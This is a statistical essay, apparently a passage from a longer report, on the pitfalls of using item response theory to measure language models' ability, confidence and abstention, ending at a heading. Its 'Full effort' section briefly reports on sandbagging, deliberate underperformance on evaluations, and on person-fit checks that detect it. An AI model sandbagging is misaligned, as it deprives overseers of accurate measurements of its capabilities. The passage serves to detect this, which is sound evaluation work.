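Language models are often less independent of one another than human test-takers are. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, but each learns the material separately, and a testing agency can recruit from hundreds of schools. Many language models on public leaderboards are variants of a few models and share most of their weights. Even models trained from scratch learn from overlapping text, and developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. If two closely related models both pass an item, the second pass adds little information.

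Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They deal with it by calculating an effective sample size, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives in a few lines. Suppose that m respondents each pass an item with probability p, and that any two of their answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share that pass is then

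p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Independent respondents would give p(1 − p) / m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If a table has n respondents in clusters of m, with no correlation between clusters, it is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent respondents.

In their medical study, Chen and colleagues counted 20 models under five prompts as 100 respondents to increase the effective sample size. Suppose that each model's answers under different prompts have a correlation of 0.8 after accounting for ability and difficulty. The 100 respondents then provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 24, independent respondents, so the 80 extra respondents add the equivalent of four models. With an average information of 0.2 per independent respondent, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.46, but software that treats all 100 as independent will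 report 0.22.

The 0.8 is an assumption, but some evidence suggests it is realistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an experiment in which models judged each answer ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model, which implies correlations between 0.50 and 0.88. For the most consistent model, doubling the judgments to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Answers to differently worded prompts are probably somewhat less alike. At ρ = 0.5, the medical table would be equivalent to 33 respondents.

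Different models' errors are correlated too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. This happened 42% of the time among 349 models on one leaderboard and 60% of the time among 71 models on another. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did accurate models, even across companies. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 2 percentage points higher for models from the same developer, and 5 or 6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Frontier models' results may therefore be less independent of each other than those of a mixed group. However, some of the agreement may come from wrong answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*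 (2024) lists 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traces some of the models' agreement on a wrong option to flaws in the test.

Studies of models as judges convert the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 for ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent models, and an effective number of only about 4.7 for 16 judges from five families.

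These numbers overstate the problem for an item response analysis, because errors also correlate when items differ in difficulty. If two unconnected respondents, both with θ = 0, answer Rasch items whose difficulties are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.39, the same as Kohli's average, because both tend to miss the hard items. The item response model already accounts for this through its difficulty parameter, b. Kohli controlled for difficulty as measured by how much human annotators disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement left a correlation of 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the 0.391, but items that people agree on can still be hard for language models.

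*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem. Five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of yes votes was about three times what independent votes would produce, which implies a correlation of 0.52 between the models' votes. Some packages are relevant and others aren't, so part of this correlation comes from models agreeing on the right answer.

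For item response work, the analyst needs the correlation that remains after fitting, which is found by subtracting the fitted probability P from each 1 or 0 in the table and correlating the remainders between pairs of rows. Respondents whose remainders are highly correlated belong in the same cluster. Developers' names don't reliably identify these clusters. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

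Treating rows from the same model as independent makes weak findings about disposition look strong. Suppose a table has five rows for each of 20 models, and confidence bias and abstention have a correlation of −0.3 across the 100 rows. A standard test gives p = 0.002. If the analyst averages each model's rows and finds the same correlation across the 20 models, p is 0.20.

Averaging is the simplest remedy. Another is to resample whole models when computing uncertainty, as Tieman and Markou (2026) do in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in 37 of them. They therefore drew models at random with replacement, rebuilt the pairs from each draw and recalculated the result. An evaluator can do the same with whole model families, although *Joint Estimation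 of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* warns that grouping rows into clusters doesn't remove dependence between clusters.

Choosing less similar models also reduces the errors they share. Tieman and Markou estimated the similarity of two models from how well a compression program shrinks their free-text answers together, after adjusting for character frequency. They then measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086, so even a deliberately varied set of models will have some errors in common.

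### No defined population

A national school test has a target population. The National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States gives its fourth-grade questions only to fourth-graders and sets the mean of each ability scale to zero (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025). On those scales, θ = 0 represents an average fourth-grader. A set of language models under evaluation has no such population to represent, and next year's set will contain different models.

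Marginal estimation usually assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution, which is a reasonable guess for a large random sample of pupils. Language models may instead cluster, with many small open models at one level, a few frontier models at another and few in between. An analyst can estimate the shape of the distribution from the data. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) does so with a neural network, and tests the method on simulated abilities drawn from a normal distribution, a mixture of four normals, or a heavy-tailed distribution. But each simulated dataset has 2,000 respondents, and few evaluators have nearly that many models.

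The assumed shape matters less in large tables. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that marginal estimates approach joint ones, which assume no shape, as the numbers of respondents and items both grow. A table with thousands of items but only twenty models has many items but few respondents.

A bigger problem is that an item's fitted difficulty depends on how many models of each family are in the response table. Different items are hard for different families, so the fitted difficulty is a compromise between them. Linking two tables corrects for a difference in their models' average ability, but not for this difference between families.

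Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for family X and 1 for family Y, and every respondent has θ = 0. Models from X pass it 50% of the time and models from Y 27% of the time. The fitted P for everyone is 0.45 if four-fifths of the table comes from X, and 0.32 if four-fifths comes from Y. A model from Y that correctly reports 27% confidence will look underconfident by 18 points in the first table and 5 in the second. It may also abstain more than models from X with the same fitted P. This would look like a more cautious disposition, even though the model may be abstaining because the item is harder for it.

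An analyst can test how much the results depend on the mix of model families by refitting the IRT model without each large family in turn, or with every family weighted equally, and checking how far the fitted P moves for the models under study. If a difference in confidence between two models disappears when the Llama derivatives are removed, it came from the choice of calibration models. Published item difficulties should include a list of the models used for calibration, since the numbers have no clear meaning without it.

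### The respondent is a configuration

A pupil may get tired or lucky, but what the pupil knows changes little during an exam. A language model's performance changes with the prompt and the rest of its configuration, even though its weights stay fixed. For models that act as agents, Tieman and Markou also count the memory, surrounding software and interaction history as part of the configuration. The order of the options also affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so Säuberli and colleagues asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in every position, and averaged the results.

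Among the 22 models that appeared on both MMLU leaderboards in *Joint Estimation*, gaps between the leaderboards remained even when both used right-or-wrong marks. These gaps varied in size and direction across models and subjects, so an analyst can't convert abilities from one test procedure to the other by adding a constant.

Measuring a model's ability in one configuration and its confidence in another distorts measured confidence. Suppose a model has ability θ = 1 when it reasons step by step and θ = 0 when it answers immediately. On an item of difficulty b = 0, its chance of answering correctly is 0.73 with reasoning and 0.50 without. If the evaluator estimates ability with reasoning on but collects confidence with reasoning off, a model that correctly reports 50% will look underconfident by 23 percentage points.

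Changing a model's configuration can also affect more than θ. Adding a calculator, for example, makes arithmetic items much easier but doesn't affect history items. The analyst can check for this by comparing the log-odds of success on each item with and without the tool. If they rise by roughly the same amount on every item, a higher θ describes the change. If they rise only on arithmetic items, a single θ will give a P that is too low on those items and too high on the others, and the model's confidence will seem miscalibrated on both.

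Providers can change a commercial model's configuration without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could detect this by sending 500 selected items to 16 commercial endpoints a second time and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The endpoints did not exactly reproduce their earlier answers, so the researchers first had to measure how much each endpoint's answers normally vary between runs. Running a short fixed set of items before and after a long study is an inexpensive way to detect a model change partway through.

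Configurations of the same model aren't independent even when each has its own θ, so they still belong in one cluster. The analyst can write each configuration's ability as the model's average plus a deviation for that configuration, then estimate how much of the spread in ability comes from models and how much from prompts or tools.

### What a probability of success means

A pupil's 0.70 probability of answering a question correctly can mean that the pupil would get it right in 70% of repeated attempts, or that 70% of equally able pupils get it right, while each pupil either knows the answer or doesn't. The statistician Paul Holland set out these two readings in 1990 as "stochastic subject" and "random sampling". Chen, Li and colleagues adopt the second, which they describe as probably more widely accepted.

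Nobody can settle the matter by asking people the same question a hundred times, because they remember the question. Classical test theory, the older approach that item response theory largely replaced, defines a person's true score as a hypothetical average over infinitely many sittings with no memory of earlier ones. Examiners rarely need to settle the matter, because they use P only to rank candidates.

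The two readings lead to different conclusions about confidence. Suppose that 70 of 100 equally able pupils know an answer and report 100% confidence, while the other 30 know that they don't and report 0%. All of them are perfectly calibrated. But compared with a fitted P of 0.70, the first 70 look overconfident by 30 points and the other 30 look underconfident by 70. The average gap is zero, so the estimate of the group's confidence bias is correct even though every individual comparison is wrong.

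Language models make the first reading testable, because nothing carries over between repeated runs in separate sessions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran three models 100 times on each question in seven datasets. They call a model capability-calibrated if its confidence matches its expected accuracy on the question, rather than whether one particular answer is correct. A single answer was a poor guide to expected accuracy. Among the trivia questions that one model got wrong on a single try, its expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and the same was true of the questions it got right.

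The results from Yang and colleagues can also be used to calculate how random the models' answers are. For one question, the variance of right-or-wrong marks is P(1 − P), which is 0 if the model always or never succeeds and 0.25 if it has an even chance. Yang and colleagues report the expected squared error of a baseline that states a random number between 0 and 1 as its confidence. That error equals 1/3 minus the average of P(1 − P), so the average can be calculated from it. For the three models, the average is between 0.01 and 0.02 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and between 0.09 and 0.12 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model therefore nearly always solves or nearly always fails a given GSM8K problem, while many GPQA questions can go either way. How well the first reading of P fits language models depends on the questions.

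Säuberli and colleagues found that most of their 18 models, especially the very large ones, put almost all their probability on one option, while pupils' answers were more spread out. The spread among pupils comes partly from differences between individuals, which sampling from a single model doesn't reproduce.

A fitted item response model could give a language model P = 0.70 on each of 100 items even though the language model reliably solves 70 of them and reliably fails the other 30. High confidence on the 70 and low confidence on the 30 would then show good self-knowledge, but an analyst who compares each confidence report with the fitted 0.70 would count the differences as error. When repeated sampling is impractical, the fitted P is therefore safer for assessing average confidence over many items than for judging individual reports. For the same reason, when confidence predicts abstention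 among items with equal fitted P, it may reflect real differences in the language model's own chance of success.

Scoring confidence against single answers causes a different problem. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and a mark of 1 or 0, on which lower is better. Yang and colleagues prove that

expected score against single answers = score against P + average of P(1 − P)

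Suppose two models both report their exact chance of success, P, on every question, but P is 0.70 on the first model's questions and 0.95 on the second's. Measured against P, both have a squared error of 0. Measured against single right or wrong answers, the average squared error is 0.21 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated only because its questions are easier for it. The raw overconfidence gap mixes confidence with ability in the same way.

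Yang and colleagues also asked each model, before it answered, how likely it was to get the question right. Estimates from gpt-oss-20b were closer to its true success rate than random numbers were on all seven datasets. Qwen3-8B did worse than random numbers on three, including SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where it scored 0.47 against 0.31 for the random baseline (lower is better). Qwen3-8B's internal activations held at least some of the information needed for a better estimate, since a simple linear formula trained on them with a different set of factual questions scored 0.06 on SimpleQA.

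The wording of the confidence question determines what the model's report should be compared with. Before the model answers, the best possible report is P, its probability of answering correctly. After answering, it may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model with an even chance of success could reasonably report 90% after a right answer and 10% after a wrong one. Each report is 40 points away from P, but together they contain more information than two reports of 50%. An evaluator who wants to compare confidence with P should therefore ask for it before the model answers. If the evaluator asks about a finished answer, the report should also be compared with whether that answer was correct.

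### Full effort

Exam candidates usually have good reasons to try, although pupils may answer carelessly when a test doesn't count. A language model can fail an item for reasons other than lack of ability: it may refuse, reach its output limit, give an answer in the wrong format, or follow an instruction to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging. Failures unrelated to ability can be concentrated in one model. Llama 4 Maverick gave 21 of the 28 answers that Kohli could not read automatically.

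These failures lower the estimated ability and make accurate confidence look excessive. For example, take a model with θ = 1 that answers items with b = 0 but spoils a quarter of its answers at random. Its pass rate falls from 73% to 55%, and its estimated ability falls from 1 to about 0.2. If it still reports 73% confidence, it looks overconfident by 18 points, although it has correctly judged its ability to do the task. The evaluator can reduce this problem by recording refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

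A person-fit statistic is the general check on whether a respondent's answers are consistent with the fitted item response model. It measures how improbable the respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers is at its estimated ability, as when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried one on language models prompted to be extremely cautious on selected items of a safety benchmark. It flagged at least 80% of these runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

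Underperformance is harder to detect when it is spread evenly over all items, because the respondent then looks like an ordinary respondent with lower ability. To check for it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate for the same model. Without an earlier estimate, θ describes only what the respondent did on the test, which may be less than it can do.

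## How benchmark questions violate the model's assumptions

Item response models assume that a single ability is enough to explain a respondent's answers and that answers to different items are unrelated once ability is fixed. They also assume that success becomes more likely as ability rises and that an item is equally hard for every respondent. Benchmarks violate all four assumptions, sometimes badly enough to put the fitted success probability P off by tens of percentage points. Some of these errors cancel out over a whole benchmark but can remain in the subsets of items that studies of confidence and disposition often compare.

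### Related items

Suppose two questions ask about the same passage, and equally able respondents each have a 50% chance of answering either one correctly. Under local independence, about 25% of them should get both right. If 40% get both right and another 40% get both wrong, something besides ability is affecting both answers, such as a difficult sentence that both questions depend on.

The usual diagnostic is Q3, a statistic introduced by the psychometrician Wendy Yen. The analyst subtracts P from each 1 or 0 in the table, then correlates the two items' residuals across respondents. In the example, Q3 is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.60. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) notes that such correlations may arise when items share incidental content. Shared templates can have the same effect.

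Many analysts examine item pairs with a Q3 above 0.2, although *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that past studies used a wide range of thresholds. Even when local independence holds, the average Q3 is slightly negative because each respondent's remainders sum to zero in a fitted Rasch model. With 21 items, the average is about −0.05. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) therefore follows a rule that flags pairs whose Q3 is at least 0.2 above the average.

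A fixed threshold works poorly with few respondents. With 20 models, about a fifth of all independent pairs will have a Q3 above 0.2 by chance, which is nearly a thousand pairs in a 100-item test. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the threshold by simulation instead. It generates tables in which local independence holds exactly, fits them the same way as the real data, and flags only real pairs whose Q3 is larger in absolute value than 95% of the simulated ones. It also estimates ability without the two items being tested. Even so, 5% of independent pairs will exceed the threshold, so a group of flagged pairs from one passage is better evidence of dependence than a single flagged pair.

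Related items make ability estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and Q3 is 0.3 within a passage. Each passage then gives as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent items. If the standard formula gives θ a standard error of 0.22, the correct value is about 0.43. An analyst who uses the smaller figure will correct too little for error in θ, and some of the effect of ability on abstention may look like an effect of confidence. The simplest remedy is to keep one question per passage. An analyst who needs all the questions can resample whole passages when computing uncertainty.

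### Dependence without memory

Benchmark questions can violate local independence even when a language model answers each one in a new session, with no memory of its earlier answers. Separate sessions do seem to make the randomness in each answer independent. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tested a related assumption by putting 20 prompts to eight classifiers 100 times each. The classifiers' answers to the same prompt were unrelated across repeated calls for all but one prompt, and one exception in 20 is what chance would produce. But Q3 compares different respondents, and two items will still be related if some trait other than ability makes certain models good at both.

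The answer format can create such a trait. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On the 250 yes-or-no questions in one task, Web of Lies, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the exact opposite. A model that always gives the same answer would produce this pattern, although the data showed only whether each answer was correct.

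Both models scored about 50% on the task, so a Rasch model would give them nearly the same ability. If "Yes" and "No" items are equally hard on average, it would predict that each model has about a 50% chance of answering a typical item correctly, although the real chance is close to 0 or 1. Suppose an evaluator studies confidence on a subset in which 80% of the correct answers are "No". BgGPT will get 20% right, and if it accurately reports 20% confidence, it will look underconfident by 30 points compared with the predicted 50%. Hebrew-Gemma will get 80% right and, with equally accurate reports, will look overconfident by 30 points.

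Luo and colleagues looked for such patterns with a latent space item response model, which places respondents and items on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

P = σ(θ − b − distance)

In the fitted map, a model sits close to the items on which it does better than its ability and their difficulty predict. Items from the same task often sat near others with the same correct answer. The score for this clustering was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all ten nearest neighbours share the item's answer.

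Some of this clustering comes from how the evaluator scores answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and compared choosing each model's answer by the probability of the option's letter with choosing it by the probability of the option's full text. Scoring by letter raised the clustering by 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13), or by 0.06 without one very weak model. A preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain the increase, because when they reassigned the letters, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19%.

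One possible correction is to estimate how each model's performance depends on which answer is correct, and leave that component out of its score. This changed the BBH rankings considerably. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but the correction moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. But the corrected scores are not necessarily better measures of ability. In the scoring experiment, a similar correction lowered the correlation between letter-based and full-text rankings of 17 models from 0.98 to 0.88. For confidence studies, balancing the correct answers within each set of items is probably safer.

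Asking for confidence in the same conversation as the answer creates a different kind of dependence. Writing "30%" may itself make a model more likely to abstain on the next request. If so, confidence will predict abstention even with P fixed, although the link might disappear if the evaluator asked for each in a separate session. Putting many questions in one conversation causes a similar problem, because earlier answers act as examples for later ones.

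### One ability or several

Parallel analysis is a standard way to estimate how many abilities a table of answers reflects. The analyst correlates every pair of items and extracts factors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much variance it explains, in units of one item's variance. Because random answers also produce some large eigenvalues, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size, with the same pass rate for each item, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of the corresponding random ones.

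With 100 items and 50 respondents, the largest eigenvalue must exceed about 6 to pass this test, so a factor that appears to explain five items' worth of variance may be noise. With 5,000 respondents, the threshold falls to about 1.3. Near-copies of the same model can also produce extra factors because their answers vary together, so the analysis is worth repeating with one model per family.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests particular structures instead of counting factors. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare six structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The paper judged each structure by its AUC on held-out answers and by RMSEA, which measures how far the correlations implied by the structure are from the observed ones. Analysts usually call an RMSEA below 0.05 good and one above 0.10 poor.

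| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

One general ability explains much of the pattern, but adding a factor for each benchmark improves both the fit to the correlations and the predictions. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts much worse, which suggests overfitting. Hardy and colleagues also found that some items remained related under every structure they tried, so adding abilities doesn't remove all local dependence.

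A single ability may be adequate within one benchmark. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a single-ability model to each of five benchmarks and got RMSEA values between 0.044 and 0.069, which indicate good or acceptable fit. But they had first removed items that correlated weakly with the total score. Those items are the most likely to depend on some other ability, so the model might fit the complete benchmarks less well.

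Forcing different abilities onto one scale distorts measured confidence. Suppose a test is half factual recall and half reasoning, every item has b = 0, and a model's ability is 1 for recall and −1 for reasoning. Its true chance of answering correctly is 0.73 on recall items and 0.27 on reasoning items, but a single scale gives θ = 0 and a 0.50 chance on every item. If the model reports its chances accurately, it will look overconfident by 23 points on recall and underconfident by 23 on reasoning. It may also abstain more on reasoning items, which an analyst could mistake for special caution about reasoning.

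Real models can have uneven profiles of this kind. Taschetto and Fileto's *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* estimated four abilities for ten models on ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, using item parameters fitted to human candidates' answers. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 84% of the mathematics questions and 87% of the language questions correctly, but its estimated abilities were 2.37 for mathematics and 1.38 for languages. Each figure comes from about 45 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap also depends on whether question difficulties estimated from human answers apply to language models, and they may not.

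### Items that stronger models fail

Stronger models do worse than weaker ones on some items, which gives those items negative discrimination. A wrong answer key can cause this. If the key to a four-option question is wrong, a model that picks at random will still match it 25% of the time, but a model that can solve the question almost never will. Misleading questions can have the same effect. For example, if a question changes a detail of a famous puzzle, a strong model may give the standard answer without accounting for the change, while a weak model that hasn't learned the puzzle picks at random and is sometimes right.

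The analyst can find these items by correlating success on each item with the score on all the others and inspecting every item with a negative correlation. Li and colleagues set a stricter threshold and dropped items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. With 20 models, a sound item with a true correlation of 0.3 will have a negative sample correlation about one time in ten, so a negative value alone doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. The analyst should check these correlations before fitting the response model, because many programs allow only positive discriminations and will report a value near zero for a faulty item.

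Wrong answer keys make strong models look overconfident. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong. A model that truly answers 95% of questions correctly and reports 95% confidence will score about 90% and look overconfident by 5 points. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence will still score 25% and look calibrated.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for flawed items by estimating a ceiling on the chance of success for each of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Average ceilings were lowest in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions, and the researchers attribute this to vague or underspecified questions. But they estimated four parameters per item from the answers of only 12 language models. The parameters stayed similar when they refitted the response model to random subsets of the items, but those fits used the same 12 language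 models. The low ceilings are therefore more useful for choosing items to inspect than as evidence that the items are faulty.

### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit measure how well an item's answers agree with the fitted curve. With x as the 1 or 0 that a respondent received, they are

outfit = average of (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

infit = sum of (x − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 when the model fits, and Rasch analysts commonly accept values between 0.7 and 1.3. Outfit is more sensitive to surprising answers from respondents whose ability is far above or below the item's difficulty. Suppose 19 respondents each have a 0.50 probability of answering an item correctly, and one has a probability of 0.95. If the last respondent answers incorrectly, outfit is 1.90 but infit is only 1.18. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore suggests a few odd answers, such as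 a strong model's failure on an item with a wrong key or a weak model's success on an item it saw in training.

Values well below 1 mean that success follows ability more closely than the model expects. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* treats this as a possible sign of local dependence. Such values can also mean that the item's curve is steeper than the Rasch curve. If an item's true discrimination is 2, a respondent one unit above its difficulty has a 0.88 probability of success, but the Rasch model gives 0.73. An accurate report of 88% will look overconfident by 15 points. For a respondent one unit below the difficulty, accurate confidence will look 15 points too low. On items flatter than the Rasch curve, strong respondents look underconfident and weak ones overconfident.

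These statistics are also noisy in small tables. If 10 of 20 respondents have a P of 0.73 on an item and the other 10 have 0.27, outfit will fall outside the range from 0.7 to 1.3 about one time in five, even though the item fits the model perfectly.

### Difficulty that differs between groups

Invariance fails when two groups of equally able respondents have different chances of success on the same item. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). To test for it, analysts choose anchor items that seem equally hard for both groups and use them to put the groups on one scale. They then estimate each remaining item's difficulty separately in each group and test the difference. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, treats a difference in difficulty below about 0.43 units as negligible and one above about 0.64 as large.

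Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran this test on translated benchmarks. They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted an item response model separately in each language, then compared the results.

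Difficulty carried over only moderately between languages. For the mathematics problems under the Rasch model, rank correlations between pairs of languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of 0.10 under the two-parameter model. Estimation error alone can't explain the low correlation, because discriminations estimated from two random halves of the models, tested in the same language, had a correlation of 0.61. For guessing floors, the correlation between languages was 0.35.

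The DIF test used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. On average, 48% of the remaining mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU, this share was 21% in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. Difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 units for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. According to Dhar and colleagues, such shifts change the chance of success by about 22 percentage points when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, or by about 38 points for items with significant DIF.

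These averages are probably somewhat too high because estimation error raises them even when the true difficulties are equal. The errors are large for very easy or very hard items, which may be why MMLU had a larger average shift but fewer significant differences. The significance tests also treat all the models as independent. Even so, shifts of this size would matter in a study of confidence. Suppose an evaluator uses English difficulties for a Swahili test, and an item with b = 0 in English has b = 1.5 in Swahili. At θ = 0, the fitted probability of a correct answer is 0.50, but the true probability is 0.18. A model that reports 18% confidence will look underconfident by 32 points, and if it abstains, it will look unusually cautious.

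Other studies assume that translating a question leaves its difficulty unchanged. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) compared the abilities of about 80 models in English and in 13 local languages, on general questions and on questions about local culture. They subtracted the local language's advantage over English on general questions from its advantage on cultural ones. The difference was positive in 98% of comparisons, and they concluded that models can reach cultural knowledge more easily through the local language.

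Translation could produce the same result. The general questions come from MMLU, which is originally in English, while the cultural questions come mainly from local benchmarks, which a language model translated into English. If translation makes an item slightly harder, English has an advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the cultural questions. The subtraction adds these two effects. Zhang and colleagues report average differences of 0.68 to 0.95 for groups of languages, so an average translation penalty of 0.34 to 0.48 could account for all of them. Native speakers checked the translated cultural questions, which makes a penalty this large less likely but doesn't rule it out.

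Item difficulties estimated from people don't carry over well to language models. Säuberli and colleagues correlated the probability that models gave to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The correlations were highest on one set of reading questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On some other questions, models gave the correct answer a higher probability when the item was harder for people. An evaluator who takes difficulties from a school exam may therefore match items that are equally hard for pupils but not for the models.

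### Contamination

Contamination violates invariance because test items can be easier for a model that saw them or their answers during training. Suppose an item has b = 0 for models in general but b = −1.5 for a model that saw it. If that model has θ = 0, its fitted P is 0.50, but its true chance of success is 0.82. If it reports 80% confidence, it will appear overconfident by 30 points, even though its report is 2 points too low. If it also answers every such item while other models with the same fitted P often abstain, it will seem to take more risks than they do.

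The error spreads to clean items as well, because contamination raises the model's estimated ability. Suppose a fifth of the items are contaminated in this way, and the rest also have b = 0. The model gets 56% of the answers right, so its fitted P is 0.56 on every item. An accurate report of 50% on a clean item now looks 6 points too low, and a report of 80% on a contaminated item looks 24 points too high. Estimating θ from a separate set of uncontaminated items prevents the error on clean items but not the one on contaminated items.

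If most models in the table saw the item, its fitted difficulty will be close to −1.5, and the fitted probabilities will be wrong for the models that didn't see it. A model with θ = 0 that didn't see the item then has a fitted probability of 0.82 of answering correctly, but its true probability is 0.50. If it reports 50% confidence, it will look underconfident by 32 percentage points.

Evaluators may be able to detect contamination from a group of answers, but not from a single right answer. On 30 items where the fitted probability of a correct answer is 0.50, an uncontaminated model should get about 15 right, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A model whose true probability is 0.82 would average 24.6. An evaluator can therefore run a differential item functioning (DIF) test between models trained before and after the items became public, using unpublished items as anchors. The comparison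 is less reliable for models whose developers don't disclose when their training data ends.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that an unusually high guessing floor is another sign of contamination, because leaked items are easy even for weak models. But weak models can also find the answer when the wrong options are poorly chosen. A high floor is therefore weak evidence of contamination, particularly when it is estimated from the answers of 12 models.

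### Saturation

An item is saturated when nearly every current model passes it. Li and colleagues dropped every item that more than 95% of models got right. In the 11 benchmarks that Zhou, Huang and colleagues analysed, few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, had an ability well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing floor, a respondent with θ = 3 has a 0.88 probability of passing an item with b = 1 and a 0.98 probability of passing one with b = −1, so most of these items add little precision to the ability estimate for a model that able.

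*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes ceiling saturation, when the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, when most models score above 90%. It argues that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete, because until then the benchmark can still separate weaker models from stronger ones. This is reasonable for ranking many models. But an evaluator comparing confidence between the two best models needs items that those two sometimes fail, so ceiling saturation is enough to make the benchmark unsuitable.

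Saturated items also limit how much overconfidence a study can detect. When a model has a 0.98 probability of answering correctly, its stated confidence can be too high by at most 2 percentage points but too low by as much as 98. A benchmark made up mostly of such items will therefore tend to make models look well calibrated or underconfident, even if they would be overconfident on harder questions.

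Item banks go out of date because models improve and published items leak into training data. An evaluator has to keep adding harder, unpublished items and link them to the old scale. Linking is easier with language models than with people, because an evaluator can run an old open-weight model on new items in its original configuration, whereas a pupil who took the test three years ago will have learned more since then.

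## Building question sets matched for difficulty

An evaluator with a good item bank still has to choose which items each model answers. The choice affects measured confidence because of the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions. If the medical questions in a study are harder than the legal ones, this effect can look like a difference between medicine and law. Matched sets prevent this by making difficulty, or success probability, equal across the conditions being compared.

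### The hard-easy effect in language models

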